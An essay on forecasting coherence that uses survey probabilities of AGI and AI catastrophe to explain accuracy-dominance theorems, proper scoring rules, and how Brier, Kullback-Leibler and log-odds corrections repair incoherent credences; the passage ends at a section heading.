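The 80 per cent chance of recognised AGI before 2100 and the median year of 2050 come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute also asked in late spring about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population.

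The answers to those two questions cannot contradict each other on their own. If the catastrophe requires AGI, a credence of 0.80 in AGI is consistent with any catastrophe probability up to 0.80, and if weaker AI could cause it, higher probabilities are possible too. Showing a contradiction requires another number, such as the panel's credence in the catastrophe given AGI.

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended in 2022, did include a conditional forecast. Its superforecasters gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. They more than quadrupled their forecasts when they assumed that AGI, or AI that transforms the economy, would arrive by 2070.

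The total risk must be at least as large as the part that involves AGI by 2070, which is the credence in AGI by 2070 multiplied by the risk conditional on it. If that conditional risk is more than four times the total risk, the credence in AGI by 2070 must be below one in four. Yet a subset of the same superforecasters gave a median probability of 21 per cent that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and 75 per cent that he would do so by 2100.

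If the questions all concern the same kind of AGI, anyone who adopted these figures could assign at most a 4% probability to AGI arriving between 2050 and 2070, and would have to assign about 50% to it arriving between 2070 and 2100. This view of AI progress is coherent but strange, and few people would choose it deliberately.

### How coherent people produce incoherent medians

There may be no one person who adopted all of these figures. For example, three hypothetical forecasters might agree that AI catastrophe requires AGI.

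| | AGI | Catastrophe given AGI | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Eli | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Farah | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Each forecaster's probabilities obey the product rule, but the medians do not. The median probability of AGI times the median conditional risk is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, while the median probability of catastrophe is 0.09. Dana thinks AGI is likely but fairly safe, and Farah thinks it is unlikely but very dangerous, so both give catastrophe a low probability. Eli's figures are the medians for AGI and for the conditional risk, but not for catastrophe.

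The medians for the three outcomes also sum to less than 1. They are 0.50 for no AGI, 0.25 for AGI without catastrophe and 0.09 for catastrophe, which add up to 0.84, close to the single forecaster's 0.85. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the single forecaster's mistake from disagreement among three coherent people.

Averages do better but can still be incoherent. The mean credences in the three outcomes are 0.50, about 0.357 and about 0.143, which add up to 1. The mean catastrophe and timeline probabilities imply a conditional credence of about 0.29, but the mean of the three conditional credences is 0.50. Publishing that mean alongside the mean catastrophe and timeline probabilities would therefore break the product rule again.

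But medians do preserve some relations. Suppose everyone in a group gives a narrow event no more credence than a broad one that includes it. At least half of them give the broad event a credence no higher than its median, so they also give the narrow event no more than that. The narrow event's median therefore cannot exceed the broad event's. Averaging curves also preserves order. If everyone's curve for occupations is at least as high as their curve for tasks, the averaged curve for occupations cannot reach 50 per cent later than the averaged curve for tasks.

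The mismatch between the superforecasters' 0.2 and 1 per cent breaks a product rule that group medians need not obey, so it is no evidence that any of them was incoherent. The AI Impacts gaps, however, break an order that coherent people would have preserved. Chance differences between groups could explain a small gap, such as a median moving from 5 to 10 per cent, but could hardly explain gaps of 56 to 104 years in four surveys. Either many researchers understood the two descriptions of automation as different events, or the wording changed their answers in a way that would make them incoherent if they gave both.

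Even so, the survey did not show that any individual researcher contradicted themselves, because Grace and colleagues put variants of the question to different random subsets of participants, with 1,714 answering about tasks and 774 about occupations. A researcher who saw both variants might have noticed the mismatch and changed an answer before submitting it. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, but because nobody had to reconcile the two answers, the data cannot show which one a researcher would have changed.

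A public spreadsheet lists the individual answers that 21 superforecasters gave in Good Judgment's first round in September 2022, which allows the check that AI Impacts' design rules out. Seventeen of them gave a single usable number for every premise and for the overall probability. For 13 of those 17, the overall number matches the product of their own six premise answers, allowing for rounding. Many of them may have calculated the overall number by multiplying, which would guarantee the match.

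The medians from the September 2022 round are inconsistent, even though most of the individual forecasts were coherent. The six premise medians were 67.5, 85, 50, 30, 13.5 and 76.5 per cent, which multiply to about 0.9 per cent, while the median overall probability was 0.3 per cent. The product was higher than the overall figure in that round but lower in May 2023. Anyone who concluded from the May figures that multiplying premises makes superforecasters too optimistic would have to conclude from the September figures that it makes them too pessimistic.

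The remaining four forecasts contain conflicting numbers. In two of them the gap is fairly small, with answers that multiply to about 2.8 and 16 per cent and overall figures of 5 and 12 per cent respectively. In another, the answers multiply to about 0.4 per cent, but the overall figure is 15 per cent. The largest gap is in the forecast of an AI expert whose answers multiply to about 0.007 per cent and who gave an overall figure of 5 per cent, about 700 times as high.

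Even these mismatches may reflect misunderstandings of the question rather than conflicting beliefs. One forecaster left out of the count gave the overall probability as "20% or around 0%". That forecaster also gave 20% for the sixth premise, and their six answers multiply to almost zero. The entry makes sense if the forecaster was unsure whether the last question asked for the chance of catastrophe given all the earlier premises or the chance that everything in the chain comes true.

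## What the accuracy-dominance theorem guarantees

If a forecaster's credences are incoherent, then whatever caused the contradiction, some coherent set has a lower total penalty than hers however events turn out. That set dominates hers, which makes hers accuracy-dominated. In the three-outcome example, every dominating set changes all three of her answers, so we can't tell from them which answer was wrong.

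### From one scoring rule to many

Bruno de Finetti proved a version of this result in his *Theory of Probability* (1974) for the quadratic rule, which penalises a credence by its squared distance from the truth. In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley covered a broad class of rules for penalising error. He found that if no rival dominates a set of numbers, the set is either coherent or becomes coherent after a fixed conversion.

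Some rules need a conversion, such as the one that penalises each number by the cube of its distance from the truth. Someone who thinks three outcomes are equally likely minimises her expected penalty under this rule by stating about 0.41 for each, not 0.33. The three numbers add up to 1.24, but no other set dominates them, and Lindley's formula converts each 0.41 back to a third. Predd and colleagues thought this conversion obscured the meaning of Lindley's theorem.

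Under a proper rule, a person minimises her expected penalty by stating her real credence, so proper rules need no conversion. For example, Predd and colleagues consider someone with a credence of 0.60 in an event. Under the quadratic rule, her expected penalty is 0.24 if she states 0.60 and 0.2425 if she states 0.65. If the penalty is instead the distance between her stated credence and the truth value (1 or 0), the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, so she does better by exaggerating.

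Using plain distance from the truth as the penalty can even favour contradictory credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Someone who gives each outcome a credence of 1/3 always has a total penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Someone who gives each a credence of 0, and so is certain that none will occur, always has a total penalty of 1.

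In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce turned these results into an argument about belief. Statisticians had used penalties to encourage honest forecasts, but Joyce used them to judge how good a person's credences are, whether or not she reports them. He argued that it is irrational to hold a set of credences when a different set is certain to be closer to the truth. His proof assumed that a reasonable penalty meets several conditions, and other philosophers criticised those conditions.

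In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce accepts that some of those conditions were poorly justified and stronger than he needed. His new proof, for outcomes of which exactly one must occur, requires a finite and continuous penalty that falls whenever credences move uniformly closer to the truth. It also requires that no other set of credences score at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. Joyce defends this last condition by arguing that, for any coherent set, a person could learn that the objective chances match it. It would then be reasonable to hold those credences, so the choice of penalty should not rule them out in advance.

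### The theorem and its proof

The theorem that Predd and colleagues proved in their 2007 preprint applies to any finite list of events and any continuous proper scoring rule, where the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the events.

- If a set of credences is incoherent, some coherent set has a strictly lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- If a set of credences is coherent, no other set, coherent or not, has a total penalty at least as low in every possible outcome.

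In their example, a narrow event cannot happen without a broader one. Under the quadratic rule, coherent credences of 0.60 in the narrow event and 0.90 in the broad one have a penalty of 0.17 if both events happen, 0.37 if only the broad one does, and 1.17 if neither does. The incoherent pair mentioned earlier, 0.95 and 0.55, has higher penalties in all three cases, at 0.205, 1.105 and 1.205.

The guarantee that no rival dominates the coherent set in turn matters because an option can be reasonable even though another is better in every outcome. Richard Pettigrew illustrates this with a game against God. Someone who refuses to play receives 2 units of value. If she plays, she picks a whole number k, and God gives her either 2^(k−1) units or 2 − 1/2^(k−1) units. A larger k gives her more under either of God's responses, so every number she could pick has a better alternative. No number is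 certain to give her more than refusing would, yet refusing seems foolish, since picking 11 gives her either 1,024 units or about 1.999.

Pettigrew concludes that an option is irrational only if there is a better option that no other option improves on. The coherent sets in the theorem are better options of this kind.

The proof treats the penalty as a kind of distance. It uses the region of coherent credences described earlier, which has a corner for each way the world could turn out and is a triangle in the forecaster's case. De Finetti showed that this region is the convex hull of its corners, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

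For any proper rule, let φ(x) be minus the expected penalty of someone who has credence x and states it. Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty is x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x², which simplifies to x(1 − x), so φ(x) = x² − x. Because the rule is proper, the graph of φ always curves upwards. The penalty for stating x when the truth is i (1 or 0) is

s(i, x) = −φ(x) − φ′(x)(i − x)

where φ′(x) is the slope of the graph at x. Apart from a constant that does not depend on x, this is the gap at i between the graph and the straight line that touches it at x. Adding up the gaps for all the events gives a measure called a Bregman divergence. Under the quadratic rule it is the ordinary squared distance between the credences and the truth.

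Now let f be an incoherent set of credences and g the coherent set with the smallest divergence from it, written d(g, f). There is exactly one such g, known as the projection of f onto the region. For every coherent point v, including the corners,

d(v, g) ≤ d(v, f) − d(g, f)

A small move from g towards v stays inside the region, where no point is closer to f than g is. The divergence from f therefore cannot decrease at the start of the move, and the inequality follows by a line of algebra. Since d(g, f) is above 0, g has a lower penalty than f at every corner.

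The second half of the theorem follows from the definition of a proper rule. A coherent person expects her own credences to have a lower penalty than any others. If a rival set did at least as well in every outcome, its expected penalty could not be higher than hers, which contradicts that expectation.

Predd and colleagues extend the proof to rules that can give infinite penalties, such as the logarithmic rule, which does so when someone was certain of a falsehood. They leave open whether the theorem holds for rules whose penalties jump as a credence changes.

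### Penalties in the three-outcome example

The calculations in this part are original. The theorem applies to credences in events, but the forecaster's 0.25 is a credence in catastrophe *given* AGI. We can instead apply the theorem to her credences in the three outcomes, since her 0.60 for AGI without catastrophe already reflects the 0.25.

Her three credences add up to 0.85 instead of 1, and the nearest coherent set under the quadratic rule adds 0.05 to each. The table gives the total penalties for this set and for the three repairs that each change only one of her original answers.

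| Credences in no AGI, AGI without catastrophe, and catastrophe | Penalty if no AGI | Penalty if AGI without catastrophe | Penalty if catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated: 0.20, 0.60, 0.05 | 1.0025 | 0.2025 | 1.3025 |
| Nearest coherent: 0.25, 0.65, 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.195 | 1.295 |
| Raise catastrophe to 0.20: 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Lower catastrophe given AGI to 0.0625: 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 | 1.205 | 0.105 | 1.505 |
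| Lower AGI to 0.20: 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.065 | 1.365 | 1.565 |

The coherent credences nearest to her stated ones are 0.75 for AGI, 0.10 for catastrophe and about 0.13 for catastrophe given AGI. They lower the penalty by 0.0075 in every outcome, which is the squared distance between the two sets of credences (3 × 0.05²).

Other coherent sets also dominate hers, but only those close to this one. A coherent set dominates hers if the sum of its squared credences exceeds hers, 0.4025, by less than twice the increase in each of the three credences. The nearest set meets this condition because its sum is 0.495, which exceeds hers by 0.0925, and twice each increase is 0.10.

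In every dominating set, the probability of catastrophe is between about 9.5 and 12.2 per cent, that of AGI between 74.0 and 76.1 per cent, and that of catastrophe given AGI between 12.8 and 16.1 per cent. A coherent set with a catastrophe probability in the first range does not always dominate hers. Credences of 0.60 in AGI, 0.20 in catastrophe given AGI and 0.12 in catastrophe are coherent, but if AGI arrives without a catastrophe, their penalty is about 0.44, more than twice hers.

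None of the three single-number repairs dominates her stated credences, because each has a lower penalty than they do in just one outcome. This would be true under any rule that raises the penalty when credences move away from the truth. For example, raising her credence in catastrophe moves it towards the truth if a catastrophe happens and away from the truth if it does not. Joyce uses the same point as a step in his proof.

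Lowering her credence in AGI fails for a similar reason. If AGI arrives without a catastrophe, this repair will have lowered her credence in that outcome from 0.60 to 0.15 and raised her credence in no AGI, which is false, from 0.20 to 0.80.

So if she changes only the number she blames, she gives up the guarantee, but she may still be right to do so. Ana, who made up her 0.05 for a journalist, should probably move to 0.20. If she trusts the resulting credences, she should expect a penalty of 0.56 for them, 0.575 for the nearest coherent set and 0.5825 for her old credences. Her expected gain from the repair is therefore 0.0225, three times the gain that the nearest coherent set guarantees.

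But Ben, whose 0.05 came from careful study, can lower his conditional credence to 0.0625, make the same calculation, and also expect to gain 0.0225. Each repair looks best to someone who has already accepted it, so these expected gains cannot be used to choose between repairs.

### Gains in the total and losses in its parts

The total penalty can fall even when some credences move further from the truth. The nearest coherent set raises all three of the forecaster's credences, but only one outcome will occur, so the credences in the other two move further from the truth. If AGI never arrives, her penalty for that outcome falls from 0.64 to 0.5625, while her penalties rise from 0.36 to 0.4225 for AGI without catastrophe and from 0.0025 to 0.01 for catastrophe. The total still falls by 0.0075.

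This matters to anyone interested only in her p(doom). If no catastrophe happens, her original 0.05 will have been more accurate than the 0.10 that replaced it.

The theorem also compares penalties within each outcome, as if a person's credences had no influence on which outcome occurs. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Michael Caie have objected that credences sometimes do have such influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts their examples into one where a mind reader controls whether a proposition is true. He makes it true if a person's credence is exactly 0.99 in the proposition and exactly 0.005 in its denial. For any other credences, he makes the proposition false if her credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise.

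Her credences of 0.99 in the proposition and 0.005 in its negation are incoherent, and under the quadratic rule the nearest coherent ones are 0.9925 and 0.0075. These receive a lower penalty whether the proposition is true or false. But if she adopts them, the mind reader makes the proposition false, and her penalty rises from almost 0 to about 1.97.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe could have a mild version of this problem, because a widely publicised warning might lead governments to take precautions. A private credence is much less likely to have that effect.

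### Accuracy and evidence

The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson worry that the dominating credences might not fit a person's evidence. In their example, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and she has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the quadratic rule, every coherent set that dominates hers gives heads a credence between about 0.53 and 0.57, so adopting any of them would move her credence in heads away from the known chance.

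Easwaran and Fitelson therefore suggest a weaker principle. If a person's credences match her evidence, a dominating set of credences shows that hers are irrational only if that set also matches her evidence and is not itself dominated. On this principle, if her credences of 0.7 and 0.6 match her evidence, the dominance argument does not show that they are irrational.

Every dominating set changes all three of the forecaster's answers, including any that her evidence supports. If her evidence supports exactly 0.80 for AGI, every dominating set's credence in AGI is too low. If it supports 0.25 for catastrophe given AGI, every dominating set's credence in that is too low, and if it supports 0.05 for catastrophe, every dominating set's credence in catastrophe is too high.

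One reply about the coin is that evidence about heads is also evidence about tails. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the chance of tails is 0.3, so her credence of 0.6 in tails never matched the evidence, and she should change it to 0.3. This repair is clearly the right one, even though it does not dominate her original credences. If the coin lands tails, her penalty will be 0.98 instead of 0.65.

Pettigrew and Joyce have a more ambitious reply, which Meacham sets out and criticises in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*. They argue that the pursuit of accuracy also explains why people should follow their evidence, so the two aims do not compete. For example, Pettigrew has an accuracy argument for the Principal Principle, the rule that someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no other relevant evidence, should match her credence to it. His argument compares expected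 penalties, using the chances as weights.

For the coin, the expected penalty is 0.7 times the penalty for heads plus 0.3 times the penalty for tails. Her original credences have an expected penalty of 0.51. The nearest coherent set (0.55 and 0.45) has 0.465, and the set that matches the chances (0.7 and 0.3) has 0.42. The credences that fit the evidence therefore have the best expected accuracy of the three, though they could do worse than the original ones if the coin lands tails.

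Meacham doubts that accuracy alone justifies this conclusion. Pettigrew's principle for comparing credences already refers to the person's evidence, and Meacham argues that a principle that ignored evidence could not yield a rule that depends on it. He also argues that the dominance principles behind these arguments are plausible individually but not together. They can conflict in the coin example, where the credences 0.55 and 0.45 dominate her original ones, but a person who follows the chances should reject both sets.

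Whoever is right about the coin, the reply helps little with AI forecasts because nobody knows the chance of AGI by 2100. A defender of the accuracy argument can still claim that evidence never fully supports an incoherent set of credences. If so, at least one of the forecaster's numbers lacks support, but she has to examine her reasons for each to find out which.

### Degrees of incoherence

She might be unable to make her credences fully coherent, especially if she has hundreds of related ones. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel therefore measure how incoherent a person is by the divergence between her credences and the nearest coherent set. They proved, as Babic explains in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, that for every incoherent set there is a less incoherent one that is more accurate in every outcome. They conclude that people who cannot be fully coherent should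 try to get close.

Suppose the forecaster moves only halfway to the nearest coherent set of credences, to 0.225, 0.625 and 0.075. Her squared distance from coherence falls from 0.0075 to 0.001875, and her total penalty falls by 0.005625 in every outcome. This is three-quarters of the reduction that moving all the way would guarantee. The bookmaker who could have made 15 cents from her original credences can now make only 7.5 cents.

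Becoming less incoherent does not guarantee greater accuracy in every outcome, though. If she raises only her credence in catastrophe, from 0.05 to 0.10, she also becomes less incoherent, because her credences now add up to 0.90. But if AGI never arrives, her penalty rises from 1.0025 to 1.01.

Babic accepts that less incoherent people are less exposed to sure losses, but he objects to ranking people's rationality by their degree of incoherence. He argues that such a ranking should not depend on luck. If Alice is less incoherent than Bob and they both update properly on the same evidence, Alice should not end up more incoherent than Bob. Babic shows that she can when they both have opinions about a coin's bias. After one toss, their ranking may reverse if the coin lands tails but not if it lands heads.

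His result depends on how incoherent people should learn from evidence, which he admits is unclear. He has them update by Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising credences given evidence, without rescaling the results to add up to 1. If they rescaled, they would become coherent after the first toss, leaving him no incoherence to compare and no ranking to reverse.

The objection does not affect the gain from moving halfway, which the forecaster would get in every outcome. However, comparing degrees of incoherence can be misleading even if nobody learns anything new. The person who based coherent credences about AGI on a dream has a degree of incoherence of 0, while a forecaster who based her three answers on years of research has one of 0.0075.

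## How the scoring rule chooses the correction

The nearest coherent correction raised the forecaster's catastrophe probability from 0.05 to 0.10 because we measured nearness by squared distance, which corresponds to the quadratic scoring rule, or Brier score. Every continuous proper scoring rule has its own distance, and so its own nearest coherent correction. Two other common distances, both based on logarithms, would raise the probability only to 0.059 or 0.068.

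### Three distances

Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, starts from any smooth function φ whose graph curves upwards. The distance from one set of credences x to another set c is then

D(x, c) = the sum over outcomes of φ(x) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(x − c)

These are the Bregman divergences from the proof of the dominance theorem, called additive because they have one term per outcome.

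Coherent credences in exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to 1, so raising one of them means lowering another. At the coherent set nearest to c, no such trade can shorten the distance, so a tiny increase in any of the credences must cost the same. The cost of a tiny increase in x is φ′(x) − φ′(c). The nearest set is therefore the coherent one for which

φ′(x) − φ′(c) = K

with the same K for every outcome.

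For squared distance, φ(x) = x² and φ′(x) = 2x, so the correction adds the same amount to every credence. If the stated credences in m outcomes add up to S, that amount is (1 − S)/m. For the forecaster, S is 0.85 and the amount is 0.05.

For the generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence, φ(x) = x ln x − x and φ′(x) = ln x. The correction therefore changes the logarithm of every credence by the same amount, which multiplies every credence by the same factor, 1/S. For the forecaster, S = 0.85, so the factor is about 1.18.

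The third distance comes from applying the logarithmic score to each outcome separately. This score penalises a credence x by −ln x if the outcome occurs and by −ln(1 − x) if it does not. Someone who has credence x and states it expects a penalty of −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x), and φ is minus that amount. Its slope is

φ′(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

This is the log-odds of x, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the outcome occurs to the probability that it does not. The correction therefore shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, which multiplies all the odds by the same factor. The factor has no simple formula, but for the forecaster it is about 1.384. Hess and Levine credit Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari with the idea of using this distance to correct credences.

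| | Stated | Squared distance | Kullback-Leibler | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.257 |
| AGI without catastrophe | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.706 | 0.675 |
| Catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| AGI | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.765 | 0.743 |
| Catastrophe given AGI | 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.077 | 0.091 |

The corrected timeline probability is about 75 per cent whichever distance we use, but the corrected catastrophe probability is 1.7 times as high under squared distance as under the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

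The correction can also depend on the direction in which we measure distance. Squared distance is the same in both directions, and Pettigrew shows that direction makes no difference to the Kullback-Leibler correction when the outcomes are exclusive and exhaustive. But reversing the third distance, using a condition that Hess and Levine derive, changes the forecaster's corrected catastrophe probability from 6.8 to 7.1 per cent. Pettigrew prefers to measure from the coherent set to the stated one, because only that direction guarantees a more accurate result.

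### Why small probabilities are the most sensitive

The forecaster's credences sum to 85%, and each distance measure divides the missing 15 percentage points differently among the three outcomes. Squared distance adds 5 points to each. The Kullback-Leibler divergence adds 10.6 points to AGI without catastrophe and only 0.9 to catastrophe, while the log-odds shift adds 7.5 and 1.8.

The correction depends on how quickly the distance grows as a credence changes, which depends on how sharply the graph of φ curves. For squared distance the curvature is the same everywhere, so moving from 0.05 to 0.10 adds as much distance as moving from 0.60 to 0.65. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence the curvature is 1/x, which is twelve times as great at 0.05 as at 0.60. For the logarithmic score it is 1/(x(1 − x)), which is about five times as great. Minimising either logarithmic distance therefore puts most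 of the correction on credences near the middle of the scale, where a given change adds less distance.

A change of a few percentage points matters little to a credence of 0.60 but can multiply a small one. Suppose the forecaster's direct estimate had been 0.5 per cent instead of 5. Squared distance would raise it to 7 per cent, fourteen times her estimate, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence would raise it to 0.6 per cent and the log-odds shift to 0.8 per cent. If her estimate had been exactly 0, squared distance would raise it to about 6.7 per cent and the other two would leave it at 0.

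Squared distance can also reduce a small credence to zero. If her credences in the three outcomes had been 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05, they would add up to 1.25. Subtracting the same amount from each would make the credence in catastrophe negative, so the nearest coherent set is 0.50, 0.50 and 0. She would become certain that no catastrophe will happen only because her other two credences were too high. The Kullback-Leibler divergence would give catastrophe 4 per cent, and the log-odds shift would give it about 3.2 per cent.

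### Dividing the outcomes differently

Suppose the forecaster splits "no AGI" into two outcomes, one in which governments halt AI development and one in which it stalls for technical reasons, and gives each 0.10. Her credence in catastrophe is unchanged, and her credences still add up to 0.85. But minimizing squared distance now divides the missing 0.15 equally among four outcomes instead of three, adding 0.0375 to each, so the corrected probability of catastrophe falls from 10 to 8.75 per cent.

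Splitting catastrophe has the opposite effect. If she divides her 0.05 equally between a catastrophe that escapes human control and one that people cause deliberately, each half gains 0.0375, and their total rises to 12.5 per cent. Whoever lists the outcomes can therefore raise or lower the squared-distance answer without changing any of her opinions.

The Kullback-Leibler answer stays at 5.9 per cent under both splits, because multiplying two halves by a factor gives the same total as multiplying the whole. The log-odds answer changes only slightly, to 6.7 per cent when she splits "no AGI" and to about 6.8 per cent when she splits catastrophe.

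The Kullback-Leibler divergence loses this advantage when the propositions overlap. The forecaster also stated a credence of 0.80 in AGI, which we could add as a fourth item, although it gives no information beyond her 0.20 for no AGI. Including it raises the corrected credence in catastrophe from 10 to 11 per cent under squared distance, and from 5.88 to 5.93 per cent under the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The second change is tiny, but it means that the Kullback-Leibler correction also depends on which of her credences we count.

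### Bronfman's objection

The philosopher Aaron Bronfman objected, in an unpublished manuscript, that the dominance theorem does not show the forecaster's credences to be irrational, because a set of credences that beats them under one score can do worse than them under another. *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) restates the objection as a demand for a single set that beats the forecaster's credences under every legitimate score.

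Two scores are enough to illustrate the problem. The table gives the penalties for the forecaster's credences under the Brier score and under the logarithmic score applied to each outcome.

| What happens | Score | Stated | Squared-distance correction | Log-odds correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | Brier | 1.0025 | 0.995 | 1.012 |
| AGI without catastrophe | Brier | 0.2025 | 0.195 | 0.176 |
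| Catastrophe | Brier | 1.3025 | 1.295 | 1.390 |
| No AGI | Logarithmic | 2.577 | 2.541 | 2.552 |
| AGI without catastrophe | Logarithmic | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.761 |
| Catastrophe | Logarithmic | 4.135 | 3.640 | 4.111 |

Each correction gets a lower penalty than her stated credences under its own score. But if AGI arrives without a catastrophe, the squared-distance correction raises her logarithmic penalty from 0.785 to 0.824. Raising her credence in the true outcome from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers the penalty by 0.080, but raising her credences in the two false outcomes adds 0.065 and 0.054. The log-odds correction raises her Brier penalty if AGI never arrives or if a catastrophe happens.

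No coherent set of credences beats hers under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score in all three outcomes. Every coherent set that beats hers under the Brier score in all three gives AGI without catastrophe at most 65.4 per cent. But to beat her logarithmic penalty of 0.785 if that outcome occurs, a coherent set has to give it at least 66.1 per cent, however it divides the rest.

Averaging the two corrections can be worse than using either one. The average puts the probability of catastrophe at 8.4 per cent. Under the Brier score, it does worse than her stated credences both if AGI never arrives (1.003 against 1.0025) and if a catastrophe happens. Under the logarithmic score, it does worse than them if AGI arrives without a catastrophe (0.792 against 0.785).

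A more careful compromise would be a minimax projection, which considers a whole family of distances and chooses the coherent set whose largest distance from the stated one is as small as possible. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) studied such projections for language models in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*. They call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent questions, such as a question and its paraphrase, which is somewhat different from coherence among a forecaster's credences. They prove that moving a model to the nearest coherent one under a single Bregman divergence brings it closer to an ideal coherent model. They report that the minimax projection over a convex family of divergences gives no such guarantee in general, and they present impossibility results suggesting that improvement under every divergence in the family requires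 very restrictive assumptions.

### Replies from Joyce and Pettigrew

Bronfman was criticising Joyce's accuracy argument. In Pettigrew's account, Joyce replies that the objection works only if someone with dominated credences ought to move to one of the sets that dominate them, and he rejects that principle. On this view, an argument can show that the forecaster's credences are defective without showing what she should put in their place.

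Pettigrew also rejects the principle but thinks the objection still holds without it. He considers three interpretations of the claim that many scores are legitimate.

Perhaps one score is the true measure of accuracy and nobody can know which. The forecaster is then uncertain about the score as well as about AI. With two candidate scores she has six possibilities to consider, one for each row of the table, and no coherent set of credences beats hers in all six. Pettigrew gives the example of Phil, who has credence 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its denial, and does not know whether the right measure is the logarithmic score or the spherical score, which is also proper. No credences beat Phil's under both scores.

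Or perhaps the idea of accuracy is too imprecise to single out one score. In that case, one set of credences is more accurate than another only if it does better on every legitimate score, and those scores give conflicting results for the forecaster.

The remaining answer is to let each person choose a score. She then has a set of credences that dominates her own under that score, so the argument works. Pettigrew finds this too demanding, because if all these scores are permissible, it should also be permissible to value accuracy without preferring any one of them.

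Joyce also gives a version of the argument based on evidence instead of choice. In this version, if one set of credences dominates another, every consistent body of evidence supports the dominating set better. Pettigrew suspects that this version still works if there is a true score but we don't know what it is, since we could know that some other set is better supported than the forecaster's without knowing which. The forecaster would then know that she had to change her credences, but not whether to move towards 10 per cent or 6.8 per cent.

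Pettigrew avoids Bronfman's objection by allowing only the Brier score. He requires the distance from one set of credences to another to equal the distance back, a condition he calls Symmetry. Squared distance, which corresponds to the Brier score, is the only Bregman divergence that satisfies it. This solution is only as good as the case for Symmetry, and it makes the forecaster's answer depend on how she divides the outcomes.

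### Choosing between the scores

Other arguments for the Brier score have similar gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes two. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew derived the Brier score in 2010 from several conditions, including that inaccuracy depends on straight-line distance from the truth. But they gave no reason to prefer this to city-block distance, which adds up the differences and leads to the plain-distance penalty that can favour contradictory credences. In the same year, Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia assumed that inaccuracy depends on the *difference* between a credence and the truth. The encyclopedia challenges the choice of difference over ratio. Replacing differences with ratios throughout allows a measure that penalises only the credences in true propositions. The dominance argument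 does not work with this measure, because the forecaster could avoid every penalty by giving all three outcomes a credence of 1.

The Brier score also penalises extreme mistakes less than the logarithmic score does, which Joyce counts in its favour. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it one chance in a thousand and another gave it one in a hundred thousand. Their Brier penalties are 0.998 and 0.99998, which are almost the same, while their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 11.5. The better score may depend on what the forecasts are for. Pettigrew cites a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that people with different practical aims who expect to face different decisions will value their credences by different proper scores. A government that would take precautions at one in a thousand but not at one in a hundred thousand has a reason to want a score that gives the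 two forecasts clearly different penalties.

The main case against squared distance concerns learning. Suppose that the forecaster has moved to coherent credences of 0.20 in catastrophe, 0.60 in AGI without catastrophe and 0.20 in no AGI, and then learns for certain that AGI will arrive. Bayes' rule requires her credence in catastrophe to become 0.25, which was already her credence in catastrophe given AGI. If she moves to the nearest credences that fit the news, the result depends on how distance is measured. Squared distance splits the 0.20 from no AGI equally between the other two outcomes, so catastrophe rises to 0.30. The log-odds shift gives 0.29. The Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplies the two remaining credences by the same factor and gives exactly 0.25. Pettigrew reports that it is difficult to find another Bregman divergence that justifies Bayes' rule in this way, and he calls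 this the primary argument for Kullback-Leibler.

*Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, casts doubt on whether accuracy can settle such questions at all. It examines penalties that raise the distance from the truth to some power. With three or more outcomes, probabilities dominate only when the power is 2, and the result fails even at 1.99 or 2.01. With 28 outcomes and the fourth power, someone who starts with equal credences would minimise their expected penalty by giving each outcome a credence of 0.25, so that the credences sum to 7. The chapter concludes that people who already believe in probabilities choose the penalties that favour probabilities, and it finds no independent justification for the version of Symmetry in Joyce's 1998 proof.

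Defenders can answer part of this complaint. Robert Williams and Pettigrew start from Ramsey's example of yellow toadstools, in which a person who must be equally confident that each toadstool is unwholesome does best to match that confidence to the proportion that are. According to the encyclopedia, requiring scores to pass this test, to be continuous and to add up penalties leaves exactly the additive and continuous strictly proper scores. This gives defenders a reason to exclude the fourth power without appealing to the laws of probability. But the scores behind all three corrections meet these requirements, so the argument does not settle whether the forecaster should choose 10, 5.9 or 6.8 per cent, and it does not answer Bronfman's objection.

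### Correcting and pooling

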